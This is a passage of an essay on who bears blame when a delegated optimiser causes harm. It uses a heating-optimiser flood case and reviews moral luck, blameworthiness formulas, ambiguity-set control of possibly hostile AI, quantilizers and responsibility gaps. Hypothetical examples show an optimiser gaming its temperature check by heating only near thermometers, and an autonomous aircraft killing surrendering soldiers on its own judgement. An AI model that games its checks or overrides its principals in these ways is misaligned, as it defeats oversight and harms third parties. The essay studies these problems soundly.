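The objective carries some information about what the delegator wanted. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues proposed a method called inverse reward design, in which an AI system treats a stated reward as evidence of its designer's real goal only in the situations the designer had considered. Suppose the manager had pictured occupied flats on ordinary winter days. "Make the bill as small as possible" and "make it as small as possible without bursting any pipes" lead to the same heating schedules on such days, so her choice of the shorter wording doesn't show that she was indifferent to the pipes. The schedules differ when a flat is empty during a frost. A system that reasoned this way would then keep some heat on or ask her. However, it would need to know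 which situations she had in mind, and she may not have known herself.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Forecasts of the score, so far the predictable part, also tend to be too high when an optimiser uses them to choose. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in decision-making generally. Suppose each estimate is right on average and as likely to be too high as too low. The option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed.

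Suppose ten schedules are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The overestimate is then the average value of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54. As Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, states the general rule,

average overestimate = σ × m_N,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the average highest value in N standard normal draws. If all ten schedules would really save £3,000 and the errors have a standard deviation of £500, the winner's estimate will average about £3,770. The manager loses nothing by picking it, since the schedules are equally good, but she would be wrong to expect the extra £770.

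The effect is smaller when some options really are better than others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average overestimate of 0.85 for three equally good options, 0.54 if neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, and 0.07 if they differ by three. The original paper gave 0.22 for a difference of one standard deviation, so the effect shrinks more slowly than they had thought.

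Applying the formula directly to all 2^240 schedules would be a mistake, because it assumes that their errors are independent. If they were, the best-looking schedule would be overestimated by about 18 standard deviations, but two schedules that differ by one valve for one hour share nearly all their errors. If the program underestimates how cold January will be, its estimates for all the schedules will be wrong in much the same way, which spoils the forecast without making any particular schedule look better than the rest. The frequency of very large errors also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports, for several families of distributions, that optimising a proxy remains useful if very large errors are rarer than very large true gains. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

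The standard remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the average. If true savings vary from schedule to schedule as much as the errors do, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and the average saving. If schedules save £2,500 on average, the manager should expect a schedule with an estimated saving of £3,500 to save £3,000. This is also a reason she might not fully trust an optimiser that reports unadjusted figures.

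MIRI accepts that the remedy works in principle, but only for someone who can trust the probabilities it relies on. The manager would need to know how much true savings vary and to have considered everything that could make an estimate wrong. MIRI doubts that people could reliably find problems in proposals that a system had optimised to look good to them.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Adjustments of this kind don't help when an outcome is missing altogether from the manager's distribution. Offering her a bet on a flood would make her think of one, just as asking her about it would. Economists and philosophers have instead asked how her probabilities should change once she has thought of it.

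Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two ways a list of possibilities can grow. In their example, someone expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She may realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits each possibility on her list into finer ones. They call this refinement. Or she may realise that the film could be a drama, which was not on her list, and they call this expansion. For the manager, thinking of the flood is a refinement, since a flood can accompany any of her three outcomes. Thinking of a worn-out boiler that leaves her £4,000 worse off overall would be an expansion.

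Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for revising probabilities in such cases. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In their theory new possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion, so the old ones keep their ratios. In Steele and Stefánsson's notation, if A and B are incompatible possibilities that the person had already considered, then

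P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P gives her probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ her probabilities after it. If the manager gives the worn-out boiler 10%, her other three probabilities fall from 70%, 25% and 5% to 63%, 22.5% and 4.5%. Her average gain falls from £2,050 to £1,445. When she thinks of the flood, the three probabilities don't need to change at all, because the flood only divides them.

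The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the manager could give the flood 4%, 40% or almost nothing. Steele and Stefánsson also deny that rationality always requires the ratios to stay fixed. They argue that when awareness grows, a person replaces her whole set of possibilities with a new one, and this can change how the old possibilities relate to each other. The flood seems to be a case of this. Once the manager realises that the optimiser can save a lot of money by letting empty flats go cold, she should probably think a £3,000 saving more likely, relative to no saving, than she did before, which breaks the rule.

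Karni and Vierø also treat a case in which people know of an action and an outcome but have not connected them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew of yellow fever but did not realise that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried it. If the manager knew that pipes freeze but never connected this with her optimiser, she made the same kind of mistake. Her probability that the optimiser would cause a flood was then arguably zero, which is a poor estimate but a defined one, whereas she had no such probability if frozen pipes had never occurred to her.

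All this concerns what to believe after a discovery, but someone may only suspect that her list is incomplete. Karni and Vierø report that, in the economist Asen Kochov's theory, such a person's beliefs consist of several probability distributions instead of one.

### "Something else" as an entry on the list

A Bayesian can reply that the manager should have added "something else" to her list, which would make it complete by definition. She could base that entry's probability on evidence. If five out of a hundred earlier installations had ended in a mishap nobody had listed, 5% would be a sensible figure.

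But expected utility also requires a value for each outcome, and "something else" covers everything from a blown fuse to a fatal fire. Suppose the manager counts everyone's losses as her own, and for simplicity ignores surprises under manual control. If the mishap can occur alongside any of the outcomes on her list, a 5% chance of one costing £500 lowers her average gain by £25. A 5% chance of one costing £1 million lowers it by £50,000, in which case she should not have bought the optimiser. Her average gain of £2,050 becomes a loss if the mishap costs more than £41,000 on average, and she can't determine from her own information whether it does.

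She could use the average cost of past mishaps, as an insurer would. This works well when there are many past cases and the new one resembles them, which is Knight's condition for risk. It works less well for a new optimiser. One fire among a hundred installations would dominate the average. Mishaps with ordinary thermostats are also weak evidence about a system that tries schedules no thermostat could produce, because greater reach, as Herrmann and colleagues use the term, brings new ways to go wrong.

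Alternatively, the Bayesian could infer the value from her choices. If she would pay at most £300 to remove a 5% chance of "something else", she is treating it as a loss of £6,000. That number would make her choices consistent, and perhaps this is all Savage's theory requires. But it measures how much the unknown worries her. An engineer asked whether £6,000 was too low would have to name things that might happen, and each one he named would move from the catch-all to an ordinary entry.

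### Deciding with a set of distributions

A delegator can work with an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution she can't rule out, instead of choosing one distribution. Suppose the manager has now thought of floods, and knows only that the chance of one without a minimum temperature is between 0.5% and 10%. Delegating is worth between £50 and £1,950, counting the damage. Manual control is worth −£200, so delegating is better across that whole range, and she can make this decision well with a distribution that is only partly defined.

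Setting a minimum temperature is a harder choice. Suppose it reduces the chance of a flood from 0.5% to 0.1% at the lower end of her range, and from 10% to 2% at the upper end. Spending the £200 then reduces her average loss by £80 at the lower end and £1,600 at the upper end. The setting is worth £200 under some distributions in her set but not others, so she needs a further rule to decide.

In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study one such rule for delegating to an AI system whose objective may conflict with the delegator's. They illustrate it with medical treatment. A treatment that works is worth 1, one that fails is worth −1, and no treatment is worth 0. The delegator knows how often treatment works in each group of patients, but the AI has further data, such as scans or genetic markers, that may reveal for whom it works. She doesn't know how informative those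 data are. She also doesn't know whether the AI will use them to pick the patients who benefit or the patients who don't.

She has two means of control. She can limit the inputs, choosing data that can't push any patient's chance of success below one bound or above another. And she can fix the treatment rate, which is the share of the group that the AI must treat, while leaving it to choose the patients. Her ambiguity set contains every distribution that matches the known group sizes and success rates and respects the bounds. In the best case the data are as helpful as the bounds allow and the AI is on her side. In the worst case both are against her. She then maximises

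η × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − η) × (best-case payoff),

where η, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on the worst case.

Suppose a treatment would succeed for 40 of 100 patients. At what Fudenberg and Liang call the distrust point, the delegator ignores the AI and makes the same decision for every patient. Treating all 100 would produce 40 successes and 60 failures, or −0.2 per patient, so she treats nobody and gets 0. At the reliance point with unrestricted inputs, she tells the AI to treat 40 patients. A friendly AI picks the 40 who benefit, for a payoff of 0.4. A hostile one picks 40 of the 60 who don't, for −0.4. The quota limits the harm, because without it a hostile AI could treat all 60.

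With unrestricted inputs, each extra unit of best-case gain adds one unit of worst-case loss, whatever the treatment rate on the line between the two points. She should therefore rely on the AI if η is below one half and distrust it if η is above. Limiting the inputs reduces the worst-case loss for each unit of best-case gain. Suppose the data can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any group with less than a 20% chance of success. At the reliance point, the AI now treats 25 patients. At best all 25 benefit, and at worst 5 benefit and 20 don't, which gives −0.15 per patient in the group.

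| Arrangement | Best case | Worst case | Value if η = 0.25 | Value if η = 0.5 | Value if η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted inputs, 40 treated | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Restricted inputs, 25 treated | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Of these three arrangements, a bold delegator should choose unrestricted inputs, a moderately cautious one should restrict them, and a very cautious one should ignore the AI. Fudenberg and Liang prove that where treatment usually fails, the best restrictions let the AI learn who will clearly benefit but limit what it can learn about who will be harmed. Where treatment usually works, the best restrictions do the reverse. They also show that the delegator should rely on the AI first in groups whose success rate is close to 50%, where the choice between treating everyone and treating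 nobody is closest.

The manager had similar controls. She could have withheld the information about which flats were empty, so that the optimiser could not single them out, or capped the number of hours any flat could go without heat. Neither control required her to predict a schedule. She could have set the cap without thinking of pipes, although it would probably not occur to someone who saw no danger in a cold flat.

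The model's worst case is harsher than hers, because her optimiser was indifferent to the neighbour rather than aiming to flood him. Fudenberg and Liang note that an AI need not be malicious for its objective to diverge from the delegator's, but they analyse only complete agreement and complete opposition, leaving partial agreement to future work. An indifferent optimiser can still come close to the worst case when the cheapest choices are also the dangerous ones, as they were in the empty flats.

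Their ambiguity set also starts from a complete list of outcomes, since every treatment either works or fails. It covers unknown probabilities, but not a side effect that nobody has imagined. η describes the delegator's caution, not how likely the worst case is. Two managers with the same information could reasonably choose 0.25 and 0.75 for η without disagreeing about what was going to happen.

### What the manager could know

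A good deal about the outcome was definite when the manager handed over the heating. She could be fairly confident that the bill would fall, if she allowed for some over-optimism in any forecast the optimiser itself supplied. She also knew some of its limits. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Similarly, the heating optimiser could set the valves in ways she didn't expect, but it could not raise the rents or sack the caretaker. Such limits depend on what the system has access to, so they are less reliable for a software agent that can send emails and run programs.

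Some limits hold even for harms that nobody has listed. MIRI describes a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random among the best-scoring options from a source people already trust. Suppose the caretaker's usual schedules cause a flood 1% of the time, and the optimiser must pick at random from the top-scoring tenth of them. Even if every flood came from a schedule in that tenth, the chance of one would be at most 1% divided by one tenth, or 10%. Likewise, the average amount of any other damage, named or not, can be at most ten times what it was under the caretaker. The optimiser saves less this way, and MIRI warns that narrowing the selection seems to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly.

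The manager could also have predicted broad kinds of outcome. Her objective rewarded the optimiser for withdrawing heat from any place where heat cost money and earned nothing. She could have seen this without reading any schedules, and it would have led her to expect some part of the building to get very cold. Predicting a burst pipe from that takes a little knowledge of plumbing, and arriving at 4% takes data on frosts, cold flats and bursts, which the engineers had and she didn't.

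## The view that the delegator answers for the risk taken, not for the result

Suppose a second manager runs an identical building in another town. She buys the same optimiser, gives it the same objective and sets no minimum temperature. Her town has a mild winter, no pipe freezes, and she saves £3,000. The two managers made the same choice on the same information, so if the first deserves more blame, it is only because of the weather. Many philosophers think that can't be right. They hold that people control the risks they take but not the results, so both managers are equally to blame, and how much depends on the risk they took.

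### Luck and blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces the debate to two 1970s articles by the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. They saw a conflict between how we judge people and the principle that we may judge them morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things they control. We follow the principle when we stop blaming somebody for stepping on our toes after learning that another person pushed her. But we also blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim happened to trip just as the bullet arrived, even though neither gunman controlled whether his victim tripped. Williams used "moral luck" for cases in which luck affects what someone is morally answerable for, and he expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction.

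Enoch and Marmor defend the principle in *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007). In their main example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and go through a red light. Arnold meets nobody, but Brian kills a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor hold that Brian is no more to blame than Arnold, although Brian's drive was the worse event, just as an earthquake is worse if it kills more people.

Enoch and Marmor hold that Brian's blame depends on how foreseeable the death was, given the information he had when he set off, and Arnold had the same information. Cynthia, a careful driver who kills someone who crosses the road unexpectedly, is not to blame at all. An opponent might object that Brian killed someone and Arnold did not, so only Brian can answer for a killing. Enoch and Marmor reply that people are responsible for an act only under some descriptions of it. If the pedestrian had been about to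 discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would also have prevented the cure, but hardly anyone would blame him for millions of deaths.

Most people would still treat Arnold and Brian differently. Enoch and Marmor can allow for that because they separate how much blame a person deserves from how others should react. Harsher punishment for Brian may deter other drivers, and a crash is some evidence that he drove more recklessly than Arnold. They also accept that Brian should feel a special regret that Arnold need not feel, but they attribute much of it to reasonable doubt about whether he could have done more. To remove that doubt, they imagine someone who must pull one of two identical handles, only one of which would save a hundred people. She pulls the other one. She knows she did nothing wrong, and Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational for her to reproach herself. Enoch later argued in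 *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either.

Enoch and Marmor also distinguish being to blame for a loss from having to bear it. An investor who loses her savings on a sound investment has done nothing foolish, but nobody has to refund her. By the same reasoning, the manager could be free of blame for the flood and still have to pay for the neighbour's ceiling. In their view, who should bear such costs is a question of fairness and incentives.

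The philosopher Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how many things a person is responsible for from how responsible she is. On his view, the first manager is responsible for more things than the second, including a flood, but both are responsible to the same degree.

A recent argument by Matt Talbert, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, concerns two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet alone would have killed him, and in another it took both. Theories of causation differ on which version gives each assassin the larger part in the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we would have to settle this before we knew how blameworthy the assassins were. He concludes that neither the size of someone's causal contribution nor the outcome itself affects the degree of blame. If he is right, we can judge the manager without first deciding whether the optimiser's choice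 of schedule interrupted the causal chain from her objective to the flood.

### Luck in the choice itself

The most serious objection, which Nagel raised himself, is that luck affects choices as well as results. A third manager might be just as willing to give the optimiser that objective with no minimum temperature, but have no empty flats for it to underheat. She takes a smaller risk only because her flats happen to be occupied. If the weather can't make the first manager more blameworthy than the second, it is hard to see how a full building can make the third less so. Even a manager's carelessness may come from her upbringing. Nagel thought that if we apply the principle consistently, the area open to moral judgement shrinks "to an extensionless point".

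Zimmerman accepts most of this. On his view the third manager is as blameworthy as the first, because she would have done the same in the same circumstances. She is blameworthy even though there is nothing in particular for which she is responsible. His position is consistent, but it makes people blameworthy for a great many things they never did. The philosopher Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the strength to resist tyranny. If she had lived in Nazi Germany, she would have collaborated. Zimmerman has to say that she is as culpable as an actual collaborator, and Hanna thinks she plainly isn't.

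The legal philosopher Michael Moore disagrees and argues that results affect blame. We resent people more when they cause harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He adds that in ordinary speech "luck" means something freakish, such as a sudden gale that deflects a bullet. A pipe freezing in a cold flat during a frost is not bad luck in this sense.

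An argument Enoch published in 2019 supports a narrower defence. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, we judge the choice by what the coach knew, and a miss does not turn a good choice into a bad one. If moral judgements of choices work the same way, we have a reason to exclude luck in results, but not luck in circumstances or character. Circumstances determine which choice a person faces, and character influences how she makes it, but the result comes afterwards and can't make the choice better or worse. This defence means giving up the claim that blame is entirely free of luck, which will disappoint anyone who thinks luck is unfair in itself. But it is enough for judging delegation, because the managers faced the same choice and made it in the same way.

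### Expected responsibility

If blame depends on the risk, it should be possible to calculate it before anyone knows the result. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to do so. They begin with a degree of responsibility, which looks back at what happened. If an action did not cause the outcome, its degree is 0. If it did, the degree is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this action alone. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the vote is 11–0, five other people must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

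Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given her beliefs before acting:

degree of blame = Σ_s Pr(s) × r(s).

Here s is a situation the person considers possible, including the facts and how the world works. Pr(s) is her probability for it, r(s) is the degree of responsibility her action would have in it, and Σ_s sums over all such situations. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The man who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold it, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

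The manager's degree of responsibility for the flood is 1 if setting a minimum temperature would have prevented it. The maker's is also 1 if a default minimum would have prevented it. The manager's degree of blame is much lower. Suppose, based on the engineers' figures, that 0.5% of winters bring a flood whatever she does, and another 3.5% bring one that a minimum temperature would have prevented. Her degree of responsibility is 1 in that 3.5% of winters and 0 in all others, so her degree of blame is 0.035. The manager whose pipes never froze has the same degree of blame.

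Chockler and Halpern intended this to measure one ingredient of moral responsibility. It leaves out what the person was trying to do and how hard it would have been to do something else.

### Counting what the alternative would have cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added the cost of acting differently. They illustrate the need for it with Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people don't usually blame him. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, their degree of blameworthiness is

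d(a, a′) = δ × (N − e) / N.

- δ is P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′), the amount by which a makes the outcome more likely than a′ would. If a makes it less likely, δ is 0.
- e is the extra cost of a′ compared with a. If a′ is cheaper, e is 0.
- N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less cost excuses.

The person's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of d(a, a′) among her alternatives a′. In the flood case, a is running the optimiser without a minimum temperature, the cost of each alternative is the average saving she would give up by choosing it, and N can be set at £10,000.

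| Alternative | Chance of flood | δ | Extra cost e | (N − e) / N | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with minimum temperature | 0.5% | 0.035 | £200 | 0.98 | 0.0343 |
| Manual control | 1% | 0.03 | £2,050 | 0.795 | 0.024 |

The manager's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.0343. She is to blame mainly for leaving out a setting that was easy to include, and less for handing control of the heating to the optimiser.

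Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of N is somewhat subjective, but the choice barely affects the result here. N has to be above £2,050, and because the minimum costs so little, any such value gives the manager a degree between about 0.032 and 0.035. The choice would matter much more if the product had no setting for a minimum and manual control were her only alternative. Her degree would then be 0.024 with N at £10,000 but only 0.005 with N at £2,500.

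The formula doesn't account for how bad the outcome is. A 3.5-point rise in the chance of a damp patch gets the same δ as a 3.5-point rise in the chance of a death. Using a larger N for graver harms helps very little, because the cost factor can't exceed 1, so the manager's degree can't exceed 0.035. Anyone who thinks risking a death is worse has to account for severity separately.

The formula also assigns blameworthiness to people who did the right thing. In the trolley problem, someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is fully blameworthy, on this definition, for the one death. Likewise, a manager with no minimum setting would have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.024, even though delegating was better once everyone's gains and losses were added together. Enoch and Marmor would disagree, because they hold that nobody is to blame when a justified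 gamble goes badly. Part of the disagreement is about words, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might call their quantity "responsibility". The figure of 0.0343 measures how far the manager's choice exposed the neighbour to an avoidable flood, but showing that she acted wrongly would require a further argument.

### Whose probabilities count

All these calculations use the engineers' probabilities. The manager did not consider a flood possible, so on her own beliefs δ is 0 for every alternative and her degree of blameworthiness is 0. This holds whether she had never heard of frozen pipes or had failed to connect them with the heating.

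If the formula always used the manager's own beliefs, she could lower her degree by not asking about the risk. A manager who asked an engineer, heard about the 4% and went ahead anyway would have a degree of 0.0343, while one who never asked would have 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore don't always use the person's own beliefs. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe. A doctor may sincerely think a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings about patients with heart conditions, and one of those patients may die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had, meaning those he would have had if he had read the warnings. The formula accepts any probability distribution, so the choice of distribution has to be justified separately.

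Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar doctor. His degree of blame is 0 if judged by his actual beliefs, but high if judged by those he would have had after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. They also mention using what he believed after the patient died, and note that different legal theories have treated all three states of mind as relevant. Using beliefs formed afterwards would make blame depend on luck again. The manager whose building flooded now thinks frozen pipes more likely than the other manager does, only because of the flood. Observers may also let the result affect their judgement, since people who hear of a bad result seem to infer that somebody was careless.

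The doctor is an easy case because he had been sent the warnings and reading them was part of his job, so we can say fairly precisely what he should have believed. The manager would be in the same position if the optimiser's manual had warned her about frost. If she could have learned of the danger only by hiring an engineer, we would have to decide whether a reasonable manager would have hired one, which is close to a question that courts ask about foreseeability. A new kind of optimiser may come with no warnings, and engineers may disagree about its dangers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people don't have complete probability distributions, expect "far from complete agreement" on what a reasonable person's would be, and suggest using a set of distributions instead.

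Suppose nobody could reasonably have estimated the chance of a flood more precisely than the earlier ranges, 0.5% to 10% without a minimum and 0.1% to 2% with one. The manager's degree of blameworthiness then lies between 0.004 × 0.98 ≈ 0.004 and 0.08 × 0.98 ≈ 0.078. The top of this range is twenty times the bottom, but the whole range is above 0, so everyone who accepts the set should agree that she is to blame to some degree.

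If manual control were her only alternative, with its 1% chance of a flood, the range would run from 0 to about 0.072. At the bottom of that range the optimiser is safer than the caretaker and she has nothing to answer for, while at the top she doesn't look much better than before. Reasonable people could then disagree about whether she was to blame at all, and no calculation would settle it. So the standard of what a person should have believed can still work without a well-defined distribution when that person skipped an easy precaution that would have helped on any reasonable estimate. It is much less useful when every option carried risks that nobody could estimate.

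One way to get a single figure is to take the lowest in the range. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to divide blame when the person assigning it knows only roughly how each party behaves. It requires that this ignorance never increase anyone's blame, a condition named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A rule in this spirit would give the manager about 0.004. It would protect her from undeserved blame, but a delegator could also use it to reduce her blame by choosing a system that nobody understands, because the range tends to be wider and its bottom end lower when an optimiser is harder to predict.

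A set of distributions doesn't help if the outcome is missing from all of them. We could then look at the manager's earlier choice to go ahead without checking. Suppose she had put 5% on some harm to other people that she hadn't thought of, and believed that a £300 inspection would halve it. For the outcome "a harm I did not list", which includes the flood, δ is 0.025 and the cost factor is 0.97, which gives a degree of about 0.024 on her own beliefs. This captures the common reaction that she should have asked somebody. But the figure depends on her estimate of how many unnamed dangers an inspector would find, and she has little more basis for that than for a probability of flooding.

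### Why she did not intend the flood

Blame also depends on what someone was trying to achieve. A landlord who left the empty flats cold in the hope that a flood would make the neighbour move out would be far worse than a careless one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether someone intended an outcome by asking whether they would still have had a reason to act if the action had made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, so he intends to kill Rufus. He does not intend to kill Sibella, because he would plant the bomb even if her fate were the same either way.

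A person intends to affect a set of outcomes if some alternative action would be at least as good for her, provided it left those outcomes just as her chosen action would. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no outcome can be dropped from it without failing this test, which excludes by-products. To intend a particular result, she must also consider it possible, and no other result she considers possible may be better for her. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death, because he considered survival possible and it was the better result.

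If the manager's bill would fall by the same amount whether or not she used the optimiser, she would have no reason to use it, so she intended to affect the bill. If the state of the pipes would be the same whatever she did, she would still hand over the heating to save money, so the flood fails the test of intention. It would fail anyway, because she did not consider a flood possible.

A manager who knew about the 4% and went ahead would not have intended the flood either. The optimiser saves money by burning less gas, and the cold flats and burst pipe are by-products that do not lower the bill. Few delegators intend the unforeseen harm their optimisers cause, so the intention test mainly separates them from people who use an optimiser as a weapon. Even the malicious landlord is a slightly awkward case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that when success is unlikely, as in a lottery, we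 tend to say that someone "hopes" for a result rather than intends it. They keep intention and blameworthiness as separate components because it is not clear how to combine them.

### When manager and maker could have acted together

So far the calculations have treated the manager as if she acted alone. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate a problem this can cause. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes that his own restraint would change nothing. They all overfish, and the fish die out. Each man's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, even though together they could easily have saved the fish.

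Makers and buyers of optimisers can excuse themselves in a similar way. If the manager is confident that the maker has built in frost protection, and the maker is confident that managers set their own minimum temperatures, each can think that a further precaution would make almost no difference. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) rule out this excuse by refusing to assign probabilities to other people's actions. They think such probabilities are very hard to assess objectively, and that using them would allow excuses that should not count. They do allow chance events with known probabilities and events with no assigned probability, such as whether a deer will move out of a self-driving car's path.

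Friedenberg and Halpern keep the probabilities and apply the blameworthiness formula to the group. They compare the chance of the outcome as things stood with its chance if the members had coordinated, and they include the cost of coordinating in e. A group of fishermen is hardly to blame if they have no common language, but very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on fines. A manager and a maker who already have a contract could presumably have coordinated with a phone call.

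Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the group's blameworthiness when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join. They chose this rule because it is the only one that distributes all of the group's blame, doesn't depend on members' names, and never gives someone less blame for contributing more.

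The table applies this to the flood, with N at £10,000 and a minimum temperature still costing £200 in lost savings. In the first case, either the manager or the maker could have set the minimum, the maker by making it the default. In the second, the maker would have had to add the setting and the manager would have had to switch it on. In both cases, the manager could still have used manual control. The table leaves out the maker's costs.

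| Who could have set a minimum | Manager alone | Maker alone | Both together | Manager's share | Maker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of them | 0.0343 | 0.0343 | 0.0343 | 0.0172 | 0.0172 |
| Only both together | 0.0239 | 0 | 0.0343 | 0.0291 | 0.0052 |

In the first case the manager's degree is half what it was when we considered her alone, because somebody else could also have prevented the flood. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Baum and colleagues that responsibility is not a pie. The degree is halved because the shares must add up to the group's total, a requirement some philosophers would reject. Friedenberg and Halpern mention David Cooper, who compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew whose flavour can't be divided among its ingredients. In the second case the manager's share is larger even though she needed the maker's help, because she could have switched to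 manual control and the maker could do nothing without her. Triantafyllou and colleagues found another fault in the Shapley value when people make a series of decisions. It can assign someone more blame for acting in a way that improves the overall result while everyone else acts as before.

It is also harder to decide whose probabilities to use when a group is blamed. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that all of them want passed. The committee's degree of blameworthiness is 0.390 if calculated from the beliefs of a member who gave each colleague a 60% chance of voting for the bill, and 0.560 if calculated from those of a member who gave each colleague a 40% chance. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's beliefs would be, and that one could use a single member's or society's view of what a reasonable person would believe.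 If the maker knew the engineers' figures and the manager had never thought of frost, their joint degree of blameworthiness for the flood would be 0.0343 using the maker's beliefs and 0 using the manager's.

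## The view that no one may be fully responsible

Suppose the maker had never thought of frost either, and neither party could reasonably have found out about the danger. Their joint degree of blameworthiness for the flood would then be 0, but the neighbour would still have a flat full of water. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap: a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer, although nobody meets the conditions for blame. Some of them expect automated systems to make such harms common. Their argument has three premises:

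1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that the harm might follow.
2. Systems that find their own ways to reach an objective can cause harms that nobody involved controlled or should have foreseen.
3. The systems can't deserve blame themselves.

If all three are true, nobody deserves blame for some of the harms these systems cause.

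The flood as first described is a poor test of this view, because engineers could have warned the manager and a minimum temperature would have cost her £200. A fairer test is a careful manager who hires the engineers and sets the minimum they recommend. Her optimiser, which learns from the building's data as it runs, finds that short bursts of heat near the thermometers keep the readings above the minimum while the rest of each empty flat gets colder. Nobody has seen the product do this before, and the engineers' estimate of 0.5% didn't allow for it. A pipe in an outside wall freezes, and the neighbour's home is flooded.

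### Machines without a manual

Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that an ordinary machine's operating manual determines who is in control. The manual describes what the machine should do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual can be unwritten, as with a candle. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

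No manual can fully describe how a machine that learns while it works will behave. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake isn't a defect either. Matthias thinks people won't give up such machines, since simpler programs can't control traffic or explore planets, and that it would be unjust to blame anyone for what they couldn't control.

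The careful manager's optimiser is much like the lift, but the original one could surprise the manager just by searching, without learning anything. Matthias worries less about programs that store knowledge as explicit rules, because people can inspect and correct them. A heating schedule is also explicit, and the manager could have read the one the optimiser chose, so she lost control partly because she decided not to read it.

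Makers often know how frequently their machines go wrong, which might seem to meet the knowledge condition. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still occur, so the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right about responsibility for one executive's wait. But the frequency is all the knowledge someone needs to be responsible for the risk she takes. A manager who knows about the 4% and still sets no minimum can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know which winter the pipe would freeze.

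### Ruling out the candidates

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers each possible culprit in turn. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft does this for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

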